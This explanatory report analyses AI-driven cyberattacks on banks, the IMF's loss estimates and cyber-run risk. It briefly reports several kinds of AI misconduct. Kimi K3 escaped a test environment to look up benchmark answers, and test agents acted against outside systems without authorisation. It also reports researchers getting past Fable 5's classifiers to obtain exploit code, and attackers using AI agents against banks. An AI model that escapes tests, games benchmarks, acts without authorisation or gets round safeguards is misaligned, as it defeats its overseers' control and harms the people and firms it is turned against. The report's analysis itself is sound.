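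By October 14, the country's Financial Services Commission had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The firms included four banks, four savings banks and two cryptocurrency businesses. Shinhan Bank reported that the breach affected about 25,000 people, while KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89 (Lee, 2026, *CEOs of major banks grilled at Assembly audit over AI cyberattacks*).

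The evidence that the attacker used AI is unusually direct. In *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), CrowdStrike described finding the campaign's infrastructure, where the attacker had left publicly accessible folders containing records of sessions with AI tools. According to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), which relays CrowdStrike's findings, the attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese-developed tool whose AI agents probe systems for weaknesses. It ran mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The attacker also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with models from Zhipu AI and xAI in some sessions. The targets in the records overlapped with the firms already known to have been breached.

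Investigators usually have to guess at AI use from the speed or style of an attack, but in this case they could read what the attacker had asked the AI for. Moon asked CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers what the AI had enabled this relatively unskilled person to do, and he answered "All of it" (Moon, *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, 2026).

CrowdStrike suggested that the attacker was a 26-year-old in China's Guangdong province but could not confirm the link (Stanciuc, 2026, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*). In mid-October regulators were still investigating whether the same group had carried out all the attacks, so the session records may not cover all 16 firms.

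The intruder used old methods, including SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a website's input. The AI did work that previously required a specialist, and several firms were easy to break into. Moon reports that the intruder got in through supporting systems for employees or loan brokers, not the core banking platforms. Regulators reviewed 555 financial firms and found deficiencies at 130, including missing patches and no round-the-clock monitoring.

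Time-to-exploit data would probably miss much of this. A flaw in a bank's own website normally has no CVE number, as Gerlach points out, because only one organisation runs that code. The attacks support the IMF's claim that AI lets unskilled people hit many firms quickly. They support its claim about shared software less strongly, because the known weaknesses are common security failings rather than one flaw in a product that all 16 firms used.

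The consequences fell well short of the IMF's scenario. The stolen data included names, contact details and national registration numbers. There were also reports of leaked card information and some outages, but on October 14 the regulators said they had found no evidence that account or card numbers had been compromised.

### Latin America, India and the spread of the tools

A group called CyberCartel used AI agents to automate attacks on more than 400 financial targets in Latin America, according to a cybersecurity start-up's investigation described in The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks*. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks*, the group stole passwords and other details from all of them. The Information's more cautious wording is safer to rely on, because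 some of the attacks may not have succeeded. Even so, 400 targets is a lot for one group, which fits the IMF's view that scale is the main danger.

At the end of October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described a separate spying operation that used ARTEX against several high-value targets. Martin reports that AI agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI have also acted against outside systems without authorisation.

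In November, India's government cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, warned that AI-assisted attacks were causing unauthorised payments at Indian financial and technology firms. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that the attackers abused trusted business procedures. They moved money rather than just copying records, and the warning came from a government agency with nothing to sell.

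## Will restricted access and specialised banking software keep protecting banks?

In May, the IMF named two protections for banks and expected both to "erode quickly". One was restricted access to Mythos, and the other was that closed, industry-specific financial software is harder to attack than open-source code. The South Korean attacker got into banks with publicly available models, so restricting access to Mythos did not prevent those break-ins.

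The IMF was right to doubt that restricted access would keep protecting banks. By November, models more capable than Mythos Preview were on general sale with safeguards, and models that anyone can download were only months behind. There is less evidence about specialised banking software. It probably still makes theft harder, but it does little against an attacker who only wants to stop a bank from working.

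### From 50 partners to paying subscribers

In April, Anthropic gave roughly 50 invited organisations access to Mythos Preview under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 of them, mostly technology and security companies, and JPMorganChase is the only bank on the list. On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many were vendors whose code other organisations depend on. Anthropic also wrote that, to its knowledge, nobody had yet built safeguards strong enough to let the general public use such a model.

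A week later, Anthropic considered its own safeguards ready. On June 9 it released one model under two names. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted defenders, and Fable 5 went on general sale with much stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the main safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who slips slightly past them will probably still get nothing dangerous.

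In April, an attacker who wanted Mythos Preview had to get it from Anthropic or one of about 50 partners. Now anyone who pays for Fable 5 is using the same underlying model as the vetted defenders, and only the safeguards keep them from using its hacking capabilities.

Amazon researchers soon found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it cut off all users. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back on June 26, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

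Every older model that Anthropic tested on the same exploit task could do it, including its small Haiku 4.5. If that result is right, the bypass unlocked no skill unique to Fable 5, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding that. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier also flags more ordinary programming requests. Anthropic concedes that probably no model can be made proof against all such tricks.

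Access kept widening after that. In August, business customers could start using Mythos 5 to scan their own code through Claude Security, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*. In October, Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access, and security teams can apply to join. Mythos 5.2, announced on November 9, is available to vetted organisations on those terms. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads), compared with $25 for Mythos Preview. Fable 5.2 costs the same as Mythos 5.2 and is open to paying subscribers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, weaker models handle many of the requests that its safeguards flag.

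The public models are closer to the restricted ones than these arrangements suggest. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday work, averages 67.6 percent with its safeguards off on CyScenarioBench, the test of long, multi-stage attacks. Mythos 5.2 averages 76.3 percent. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld in April, scored 29.2 percent, and Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Anyone who found a general way around the safeguards on Opus 5.5 would probably have a better hacking model than Mythos Preview.

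OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scores 61 percent, but Anthropic notes that each company's scores come from different tasks. Comparisons between different companies' models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Mythos Preview, are therefore unreliable.

### Rival models and downloadable ones

Anthropic wrote in June that it expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. By one measure, OpenAI had already caught up in May, when GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's first result on AISI's 32-step network attack. Adrian and colleagues describe GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI announced shortly after Mythos, as broadly similar to it in capability.

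OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models on computers they control, so they can block requests and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by publishing the weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy without an outside classifier checking their requests. Users can also retrain their copy to stop it refusing, and the developer can't recall it.

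The strongest open-weight model of the summer was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. On average, K3 reached step 17. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps with their safeguards disabled, and GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open-weight models, reached step 11. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

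K3 was much weaker at building exploits. The institutes tested it on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. It never managed to run its own instructions on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of them. So by July, the protection from restricted access had weakened more for poorly defended networks than for up-to-date software.

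Three months later, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish its weights by November 4. The company said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data so that the model would not extend what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of how often a model can exploit real software flaws.

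| Model | Score on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |

The score rose by 48 points without the cyberattack material and would have risen by 57 with it, so removing the material seems to have had a small effect compared with everything else that improved. The exact numbers are less certain, because Moonshot graded its own test and K3 had escaped a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online.

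The likely reason is that models get better at hacking as they get better at code, reasoning and autonomy. Adrian and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview gained the skill this way and was not trained specifically to hack. If the same is true of other models, any company that builds a much better programming assistant also builds a much better hacking tool, whether it wants to or not. To avoid this, it would have to make the model worse at programming, which few companies will do.

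AISI estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Counting from April 7, a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between early August and early November. It could take somewhat longer, because Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend. Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived near the end of that window, but an in-house score isn't enough to establish whether it is as good as Mythos Preview.

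The Decoder reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training its K3 model on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, some of a restricted model's general ability can spread through its public version without anyone stealing the weights.

### What a head start buys

Patching a flaw can take longer than exploiting it, so the argument for restricting access is that defenders who get the model first can fix some flaws before attackers find them. Banco de España's *Financial Stability Implications of Technological Disruption in Cyber Security* (2026) likewise describes the restriction's purpose as developing defences before any wider commercial release. By June the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical.

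Suppose defenders find 1,000 serious flaws in software that banks use, and the software's makers can fix 100 a month. If attackers get a comparable model after six months, that head start will have cut the number of open flaws to 400. If the makers could fix 200 a month, they would finish in five months. Doubling the speed of repair would do more good than adding two or three months to the head start. It is also more feasible, because the length of the head start depends on what OpenAI, Moonshot and DeepSeek do.

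This is roughly why the IMF wrote in May that "temporary containment is unlikely to substitute for durable defenses". Anthropic took a similar view in June, writing that cheap, fast models with strong hacking skills were "around the corner" and that the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and patching flaws.

Restricting access also hurts defenders. In April Anthropic decided which organisations could use its best model for defence, and euro-area banks were among those left out. The June export controls showed that even a chosen partner can lose access overnight. When the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. A bank that builds its defences around a restricted model needs a plan for periods when the model isn't available.

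### Code that attackers can't see

The IMF's second protection depends on how much of a program an attacker can examine. Programmers write source code, which people can read. Other software translates it into machine instructions and usually discards most of the names and comments that explain what each part is for.

An attacker who targets an open-source program can download the source code, run many copies on private computers and crash them repeatedly without anyone noticing. For a closed commercial program, the attacker may have only the machine instructions and must first work out what they do. A bank's internal ledger is harder still, because it may run only on the bank's own servers. If so, the attacker can't get a copy and has to send requests from outside and study the replies.

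A model's advantage is that it can make thousands of cheap attempts, as Mythos Preview did on open-source software. It would lose much of that advantage against a live bank, because each failed attempt would give the bank a chance to notice and block the attacker.

Closed commercial programs offer less protection than specialised banking software. Mythos Preview found serious flaws in every major operating system, a group that normally includes Microsoft's Windows, whose source code is not public. Microsoft was a Glasswing partner and may have helped, so this doesn't prove that the model can find such flaws without the source code. But Anthropic expected partners to use it for "black box testing of binaries", which means examining compiled programs without their source code.

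Adrian and colleagues make two claims about specialised software that seem to conflict. They say AI's limited effectiveness against bespoke systems reduces the risk, but they also warn that advanced models can find and exploit flaws in old or specialised code, written in languages that human attackers find hard to read. They don't reconcile the claims or give a test result for either.

Attackers face two barriers with specialised banking software: getting hold of the code and understanding it. Many banks still run important systems in COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that few younger programmers learn. Until recently, a thief who stole a bank's COBOL code also needed a specialist to read it. AI may remove that need. Anthropic says models like Mythos Preview can rebuild old code in safer languages, which also requires them to understand it. But attackers would still have to get the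 code, so a bank's old systems remain hard to attack while their code stays private. They could become much easier targets if an intruder steals the code or a careless supplier leaks it.

But bespoke banking programs run on the shared operating systems and libraries (ready-made code that many programs reuse) that worry the IMF. An attacker who takes over the operating system under a payments program can shut the program down or lock up its data without understanding its code. Secretly moving money to another account is harder, because the attacker must know how the program and the bank's checks work. Specialised software therefore protects a bank better against theft than against disruption, and the IMF's scenario is mostly about disruption. Mainframes, the large computers that run many banks' ledgers, have less common operating systems of their own, but customers and staff reach them through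 ordinary websites, phone apps and office computers.

The South Korean attacks are consistent with this. SQL injection doesn't require the source code, so the intruder could exploit basic flaws in internet-facing software even though it was built for one firm. The intruder didn't get in through the core banking platforms, but that could be because they were well protected or because there was no need to attack them.

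A vendor may sell the same closed, industry-specific software to dozens of banks, and a flaw in it then exposes them all. Adrian and colleagues add that bespoke applications from small vendors can take longer to patch, which is a particular problem in poorer countries.

Private code gives banks an advantage because they can show it to a model and attackers usually can't. Even the public Fable 5.1 will search source code for vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic. This helps both attackers and defenders when the software is open source, but for a bank's own ledger software it mainly helps the bank, provided the bank runs the search and fixes what it finds before anyone steals the code.

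## How large could a bank's losses from a cyberattack be?

A successful cyberattack usually costs a bank a sum it can easily afford. The IMF's May warning about solvency concerned the exceptions, and its own estimates support that warning for small banks. The IMF estimates that the largest cyber loss at any financial firm in a country is about $152 million in a median year and $2.2 billion once in ten years. A loss of $2.2 billion would wipe out a small bank, but it is less than 1 percent of the capital of a very large one.

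### What firms report losing

Both figures come from the April 2024 chapter behind the May warning. Barbosa, Chen and colleagues used Advisen, a commercial database that covers more than 170,000 cyber events at about 90,000 companies. Advisen collects the events, which include accidents as well as attacks, from news reports, government records and data vendors.

A direct loss is what the incident itself costs the firm: repairs, fines, any ransom, and income lost while systems are down. The median direct loss was about $0.4 million, and three-quarters of the losses were below $2.8 million. The median for attacks was about $0.5 million, more than five times the median for accidents. A loss of that size would be about 0.05% of the capital of a bank with $1 billion of capital.

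A few losses are far larger than the median loss. In January 2024 scammers used a faked video call to trick a multinational firm's employees into transferring $26 million, about 65 times the median. Some incidents in the database cost hundreds of millions. A bank's solvency depends on these rare losses, and the median doesn't help estimate them.

### Estimating the largest loss

Billion-dollar cyber losses are too rare for anyone to estimate their probability by counting them. Barbosa and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that engineers use for rare extremes such as floods. They kept only the largest loss in each country each year and fitted a curve, the generalized extreme value distribution, to those maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent losses roughly follows this curve, much as the average of many independent numbers roughly follows a bell curve.

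If M is the largest loss in a year, the probability that it is no more than x is:

P(M ≤ x) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

The formula applies when ξ is not zero and the square bracket is positive. The location μ is roughly a typical year's maximum, and the scale σ sets how widely the maxima vary. The shape ξ determines how slowly the probability falls as losses grow. The chapter's technical annex, the IMF's *Cyber Risk* (2024), puts ξ at 1.32.

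That is a very high value. It means that, among large losses, one ten times bigger is only about 5.7 times rarer. Each tenfold increase in size adds more to the average loss than the one before, so the average is mathematically infinite. No firm can lose an infinite amount, so the curve must become unrealistic for large enough losses. But other researchers have also found extremely skewed cyber losses. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) lists earlier results equivalent to a ξ of about 1.4 to 1.7. Bouveret's *Estimation of losses due to cyber risk for financial institutions*, which covers only attacks on financial firms, also found that rare, very large losses were much more common than a bell curve would predict.

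Rearranging the formula gives the loss that a year's maximum stays below with probability p:

x = μ + (σ/ξ)[(−ln p)^(−ξ) − 1]

With ξ at 1.32, the term in square brackets is 0.62 for a median year (p = 0.5) and 18.5 for a one-in-ten year (p = 0.9). The IMF puts losses in those years at $141 million and about $2.5 billion for firms of all kinds, which implies a μ of about $59 million and a σ of about $173 million.

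For a once-in-a-century year (p = 0.99), the same curve gives a bracket of 433 and a loss of $57 billion, twice the direct losses that Advisen recorded at all companies worldwide between 2020 and early 2024. The IMF was right not to publish a once-in-a-century figure, because estimates of such rare losses can go far beyond the data. *Bayesian Extreme Value Theory with Hawkes-AR-Gumbel Dependence for Extreme CVaR Estimation* (2026) recounts earlier research on banks' losses from fraud, errors and system failures, in which estimating a once-in-a-thousand-years loss could mean extrapolating to a hundred times the largest loss on record.

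### Whose loss it is

Each year, there is about a 10 percent chance that the largest loss at any firm in a country will be at least $2.5 billion. A heading above one of the chapter's charts wrongly describes this as the probability that "a firm" suffers such a loss. If each of the 90,000 companies in the database had a 10 percent chance, about 9,000 of them would lose $2.5 billion each year, or more than $22 trillion in total, whereas Advisen recorded almost $28 billion in losses over four years.

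The odds for a single bank are much lower. If a country has 1,000 financial firms that all face the same risk, a loss that hits one of them every ten years would hit any given firm about once in 10,000 years. In practice, large banks bear more of that risk because they have more to lose.

| Largest loss in a country in a year | Median year | Once in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All firms, 2017 | $58 million | $536 million |
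| All firms, 2021 | $141 million | $2,490 million |
| Financial firms, 2017 | $21 million | $285 million |
| Financial firms, 2021 | $152 million | $2,247 million |

Barbosa and colleagues conclude from the rise between 2017 and 2021 that the risk of extreme losses has been increasing. They may be right, but comparing two years gives only weak evidence of a trend because, according to the annex, the once-in-ten-years figure fluctuates substantially over time.

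Two of the numbers for 2021 also can't both be right for the same country. The median estimate of the largest loss is $141 million for all firms and $152 million for financial firms, but "all firms" includes financial firms, so its largest loss can't be smaller. The IMF may have weighted countries differently in the two calculations, or the estimates may be imprecise enough to cause the discrepancy.

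The IMF averaged the curves of several countries and gave more weight to those with the largest losses, so its estimate for "a country" probably fits the United States better than Spain. A rough check supports this. If each of the 13 countries in the sample had a $2.2 billion loss at a financial firm once in ten years, their losses would total at least $29 billion a decade. But financial firms worldwide reported direct losses of almost $12 billion in the two decades from 2004.

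### From a loss to insolvency

Barbosa and colleagues calculate that $2.5 billion is about 800 percent of the average firm's operating income, which is roughly what a firm earns from its business before interest and tax. They say a loss of that size could threaten the affected firm's liquidity and solvency. But the average firm in this comparison earns only about $310 million a year, and a firm that loses $2.5 billion is probably much bigger. According to the annex, the IMF could not match enough of the losses to individual firms' accounts to make a direct comparison.

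For solvency, the relevant comparison is with capital. Here is what a $2.2 billion loss does to two invented banks:

| | Small bank | Very large bank |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | $10 billion | $3 trillion |
| Capital before the attack | $1 billion | $250 billion |
| Capital after the attack | minus $1.2 billion | $247.8 billion |
| Loss as a share of capital | 220% | 0.9% |

The loss makes the small bank insolvent. If the very large bank makes $30 billion a year in profit, it earns back the loss in less than a month. Even the implausible $57 billion loss would take less than a quarter of its capital.

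The small bank is less likely to be ruined than the table suggests, though, because repairs, fines and lost income all tend to grow with the size of a business. A loss of $2.2 billion is 22 percent of this bank's assets. To lose that much, it would probably have to lose the assets themselves, for example through fraudulent payments it can't recover.

But a bank can be in serious trouble well before its capital runs out, because regulators require it to keep a minimum amount. If the small bank's minimum is $800 million, a loss of $200 million uses up all the capital it holds above that. Such a loss is still 400 times the loss from the median attack, but it is far more believable for a bank of this size than $2.2 billion. Capital rules already account for cyber losses to some extent as part of operational risk, which also includes fraud and system failures.

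Direct losses alone therefore mainly endanger individual small and medium-sized banks, and a financial system can normally survive the failure of one of those. A cyberattack could threaten the solvency of a very large bank, but probably only if it set off mass withdrawals or hit many institutions at once.

The chapter's own example of a damaged company is mild. In 2019, two years after a huge data breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax, the rating agency Moody's lowered the outlook for Equifax's credit rating from stable to negative. A negative outlook means the rating may be downgraded, which is much less serious than insolvency.

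### What share prices add

Reported direct losses leave out indirect costs, such as lost customers, a damaged reputation and extra spending on security. Nobody knows these costs well. The chapter cites estimates of the total cost of cyber incidents ranging from 1 to 10 percent of the world's annual output.

Barbosa and colleagues tried to capture both kinds of loss using share prices, since investors should mark a company down by the full amount they expect it to lose. They studied 836 incidents at listed companies between 2012 and 2023, of which 644 were attacks. For each company, they estimated how its shares normally move with the market, then measured how far the shares departed from that pattern around the incident. If the market falls by 1 percent and a share that usually matches it falls by 1.2 percent, the unexplained fall is 0.2 percentage points.

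Taken together, the incidents showed no significant average effect on returns. Returns were 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points lower after attacks specifically, but the statistical evidence for this was weak. The fall was larger and clearer at small firms, at 0.3 to almost 0.6 percent. The largest falls followed disruption of networks and websites, which is closer than data theft to what the IMF fears.

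The falls amount to as much as $90 million in market value. In about 90 percent of cases, the fall was larger than the reported direct loss. Barbosa and colleagues take this as evidence that direct losses understate the total cost.

That is probably true, but the 90 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the annex, the IMF calculated market-value losses only for companies whose unexplained return was negative. Even if incidents had no effect, when a $10 billion company's shares happened to fall by 1 percent that week, the IMF would record a loss of $100 million, or 250 times the median direct loss. It would not count a company whose shares happened to rise. Some of the gap between market losses and direct losses therefore comes from random price movements.

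Even a real fall in the share price does not make a bank insolvent, because the capital in its accounts stays the same. It does make new capital more expensive to raise, and the bank may need some after a large loss. Adding the fall in market value to the direct loss would count the direct loss twice, because the lower share price already reflects it.

### Few data points, from before capable AI

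The extreme-value estimate uses a small fraction of the 170,000 events. The IMF dropped countries with fewer than ten recorded losses a year, which left 6,949 losses in 13 countries, including India as the only emerging economy. The method then keeps the largest loss in each country each year, so the IMF's preferred version of the model uses just 46 data points.

With so few observations, the shape of the curve is hard to estimate. The annex gives ξ a standard deviation of 0.22. With μ and σ at the values worked out above, the once-in-ten-years loss is $1.8 billion if ξ is one standard deviation lower and $3.5 billion if it is one standard deviation higher. This range doesn't include the uncertainty in μ and σ.

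The estimated losses also depend on the choice of model. The IMF tried six versions, with values of ξ from 0.88 to 2.12. It says it chose the version with 1.32 based on two standard measures of fit and because the results were intuitive. But the version with 0.88 scored better on both measures, so the IMF must have chosen 1.32 because its results were more intuitive. With ξ below 1, the average loss is no longer infinite, and the probability of a loss falls faster as its size increases.

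Under-reporting is another source of error. Many countries do not require firms to report incidents, and firms that worry about their reputation may choose not to. The missing incidents are probably mostly small, since a billion-dollar loss is hard to hide. If so, the true median loss is below $0.4 million, and the estimates of the largest losses are less affected.

The extreme-value losses, like the rest of the chapter's data, predate capable AI. They run from 2012 to 2021 according to the chapter, but from 2012 to 2022 according to the annex.

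The IMF's curve can still give a rough idea of what more attacks would mean. If AI doubled the number of attacks, and each was independent and as costly as before, the chance of a year without a $2.5 billion loss would fall from 90 percent to 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9). Such a loss would then happen about once in five years instead of once in ten. The once-in-ten-years loss would more than double, to about $6.3 billion, because the losses are so skewed and every extra attack is another chance of an enormous one.

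The assumption that each attack will stay as costly as before may be wrong in either direction. If AI mostly helps unskilled attackers break into small, poorly defended firms, the number of incidents could double while the largest loss hardly changes. If it helps skilled attackers get into the largest banks, the largest loss could grow much more than that assumption implies.

### Other estimates

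Other studies cover parts of the question that the IMF's method misses. *Cyber Vulnerabilities at Large US Financial Institutions and Their Third-Party Service Providers* (Chang, Dice and colleagues, 2025) used a commercial risk model to compare the largest US banks with other large financial firms. The banks were less vulnerable to attack but faced larger losses relative to their size. Size may therefore protect large banks less than the invented example suggests, though their losses could still be small compared with their capital.

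The rating agency Fitch and the modelling company CyberCube simulated attacks on technologies that many firms share, and estimated the effects on 4,900 US banks over one year. According to Banking Exchange's *‘Systemic’ Cyberattack Presents Real Risk for US Banks*, the banks could withstand the average losses, but rare events could do material damage. The IMF's figures, which come from a different method, show much the same pattern.

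Aria Zhang, Rosie Collins and Cavan O'Connor-Close estimated that cyber incidents cost New Zealand's banks an average of NZ$104 million a year. Scoop's *Cyber Incident Cost Estimates And The Importance Of Building Resilience* reports that this was 2 to 3 percent of annual profits, and that there was a 5 percent chance in any year of costs above NZ$2.3 billion. On those numbers, a NZ$2.3 billion loss would take between a third and two-thirds of a year's profits, which would be painful, but the banks could cover it without touching their capital.

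A supervisor could better estimate the possible losses by testing how much capital each bank would lose in the same severe attack. The European Central Bank ran a cyber stress test in 2024, but it assessed how well banks could respond and recover. *Disciplining digital risk* describes it as a qualitative exercise with no direct consequences for capital.

The IMF's later work has not replaced the 2024 estimates. Adrian and colleagues refer to the 2024 chapter in their June Note. The two analytical chapters of the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2026* (2026) cover hedge funds and tokenization (recording assets such as bonds as digital tokens), and Vamvakidis and Wu give no figure for cyber losses in their summary of the report.

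Vamvakidis and Wu cite the IMF's adverse scenario for the world economy, in which banks with 22 percent of global banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, compared with 18 percent a year earlier. They do not attribute this shortfall to a cyberattack. But if a downturn had already pushed a bank close to its minimum, a cyber loss much smaller than those in the IMF's extreme-value estimates could push it below.

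## How could a cyberattack make depositors and lenders withdraw their money?

A bank with plenty of capital can fail within days if too many depositors and lenders want their money back at once. The IMF's warning is partly about this risk. An attack that stops payments or makes customers doubt their balances could start these withdrawals, even without causing a large loss. Past attacks on US banks have led to only modest, slow outflows, and in 2018 the largest US banks had enough cash and easy-to-sell assets to survive a very large run. But smaller banks lose more deposits after an attack, and some attacks could leave a central bank unable to help.

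### Why customers might run

Banks promise to repay many deposits on demand but lend most of the money out for years. That works as long as few customers withdraw on the same day. Once customers expect others to withdraw, each has a reason to go first, while the bank still has cash.

A cyber run is a mass withdrawal of deposits set off by a cyber incident. In *Cyber Runs*, Duffie and Younger (2019) describe how an attacker might cause one by stealing deposits, locking customers out of their accounts or corrupting the account records. They worry most about wholesale depositors, meaning companies, investment funds and other institutions rather than households. A household can usually wait a day to reach its account, but a company that has to pay wages that afternoon, or a fund that has to settle trades, may default on its obligations if it can't get to its money. Such depositors therefore have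 good reason to move their money at the first sign of trouble.

Customer loyalty would do little to stop a run caused by a cyberattack. Long-standing customers may hesitate to join an ordinary run because withdrawing their money would show that they doubt the bank's finances, but moving it because the bank's computers are under attack implies no such doubt. Duffie and Younger therefore expect a cyber run to be larger than the run that current rules prepare banks for, with more of the withdrawals in the first few days.

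Customers of other banks may also withdraw their money. If Bank A reports a serious attack, customers of Bank B may suspect that the attacker is in their bank too. Even those who don't believe it may withdraw because they expect others to. Something similar happened in 2008 after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Institutions withdrew money from one type of money market fund (a pool of short-term loans that investors use much like a bank account) at a peak rate of more than 10 percent a day. Most of that money came out of funds with no significant exposure to Lehman.

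Lenders can also withdraw their money. The securities arms of some large US banks each borrow more than $100 billion overnight, with bonds as collateral. Good collateral normally reassures lenders, but they need their cash back the next morning and may refuse to lend if an attack could freeze that cash. Duffie and Younger consider this plausible in an extreme event, though they don't expect it even in a severe cyber run.

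A cyberattack can also give depositors and lenders less reason to rush to withdraw. PYMNTS's *Fed Study* quotes researchers who say that an attack may stop the bank from paying anyone, which leaves little advantage in being first. They add that customers who don't know how far the attack has spread may withdraw from parts of the bank that still work. An outage might also only delay withdrawals until the systems come back.

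### What happened after past attacks

Using data on US banks from 2014 to 2022, Barbosa and colleagues compared each bank's deposits after a cyberattack with the level expected from its own history and the conditions at the time. Across all banks, the outflows were modest and somewhat persistent. At smaller banks, defined as the bottom two-thirds by deposits, both household and wholesale deposits were about 5 percent lower roughly six quarters after the attack.

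For a bank with $1 billion of deposits, that means roughly $50 million less after a year and a half than it would otherwise have had. The loss is significant, but a bank can easily plan for a decline that slow. But the data are quarterly, so they would not show a panic in which money left and came back within a few weeks. Attacks were also rare, occurring in about 1 percent of observations. According to the IMF's technical annex, outflows were modestly larger after attacks that affected many accounts.

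Other research suggests that most of the money moves to other banks nearby. *Ruffle Feathers* (2026) compares branches of attacked US banks with branches of similar banks between 2010 and 2023. The attacked banks' branches lost deposits while competitors in the same county gained them. *Cyberattacks on Small Banks and the Impact on Local Banking Markets* finds that after a successful attack, deposit growth falls at small banks but not at large ones, and large banks gain local market share. Small borrowers then find it harder to get credit.

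Depositors left the bank that had the problem but still trusted other banks, which is the opposite of contagion. They may not do the same after an attack on shared software, when nobody would know which banks were safe. Barbosa and colleagues note that past incidents had little effect on financial transactions, so the data contain few examples of attacks that disrupt them, the kind that would worry a corporate treasurer most.

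IMF staff wrote in April 2024 that no significant cyber run had yet occurred. There appears to have been none since, although a run on a small bank could go largely unnoticed. The South Korean attacks of autumn 2026 led to no known mass withdrawal. The June Note by Adrian and colleagues gives two examples of recent disruptions, a technical problem at the Bank of England in 2023 and an outage of the euro area's payment services in February 2025, neither of which was a run.

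### The IMF's "reverse outflow" test

Past attacks are a poor guide to an extreme case, so Barbosa and colleagues also asked how large a withdrawal a big bank could withstand before its liquidity coverage ratio fell below the required 100 percent. This ratio is the bank's easily sold assets divided by the net cash outflows it should expect over 30 days of stress.

The bank calculates the expected outflows by multiplying the amount of each kind of deposit by a rate that regulators set. In the United States, the rate is 3 percent for stable household deposits, 25 percent for wholesale deposits that customers use for daily business, and 40 percent for other wholesale deposits.

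A hypothetical bank has liquid assets of 130 and expected net outflows of 100, so its liquidity coverage ratio is 130 percent. It also has wholesale deposits of 200, and the rule counts 40 percent of them as expected outflows, which is 80 of the 100. The bank pays every withdrawal out of its liquid assets.

| | Before | After 15% of wholesale deposits leave | After 25% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid assets | 130 | 100 | 80 |
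| Expected outflows, recalculated | 100 | 88 | 80 |
| Ratio with recalculated outflows | 130% | 114% | 100% |
| Ratio with outflows fixed at 100 | 130% | 100% | 80% |

Expected outflows fall because the bank no longer has to plan for the withdrawn money to leave. When customers withdraw 50, expected outflows fall by 40 percent of that amount, or 20. This takes them from 100 to 80, the same as the bank's remaining liquid assets. If expected outflows stayed at 100, the bank would reach the limit after losing only 15 percent.

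The IMF recalculates the outflows. Its formula for the withdrawal that brings the ratio down to exactly 100 percent, which it calls the reverse outflow rate, is:

R = (liquid assets − expected net outflows) / [deposits × (1 − outflow rate)]

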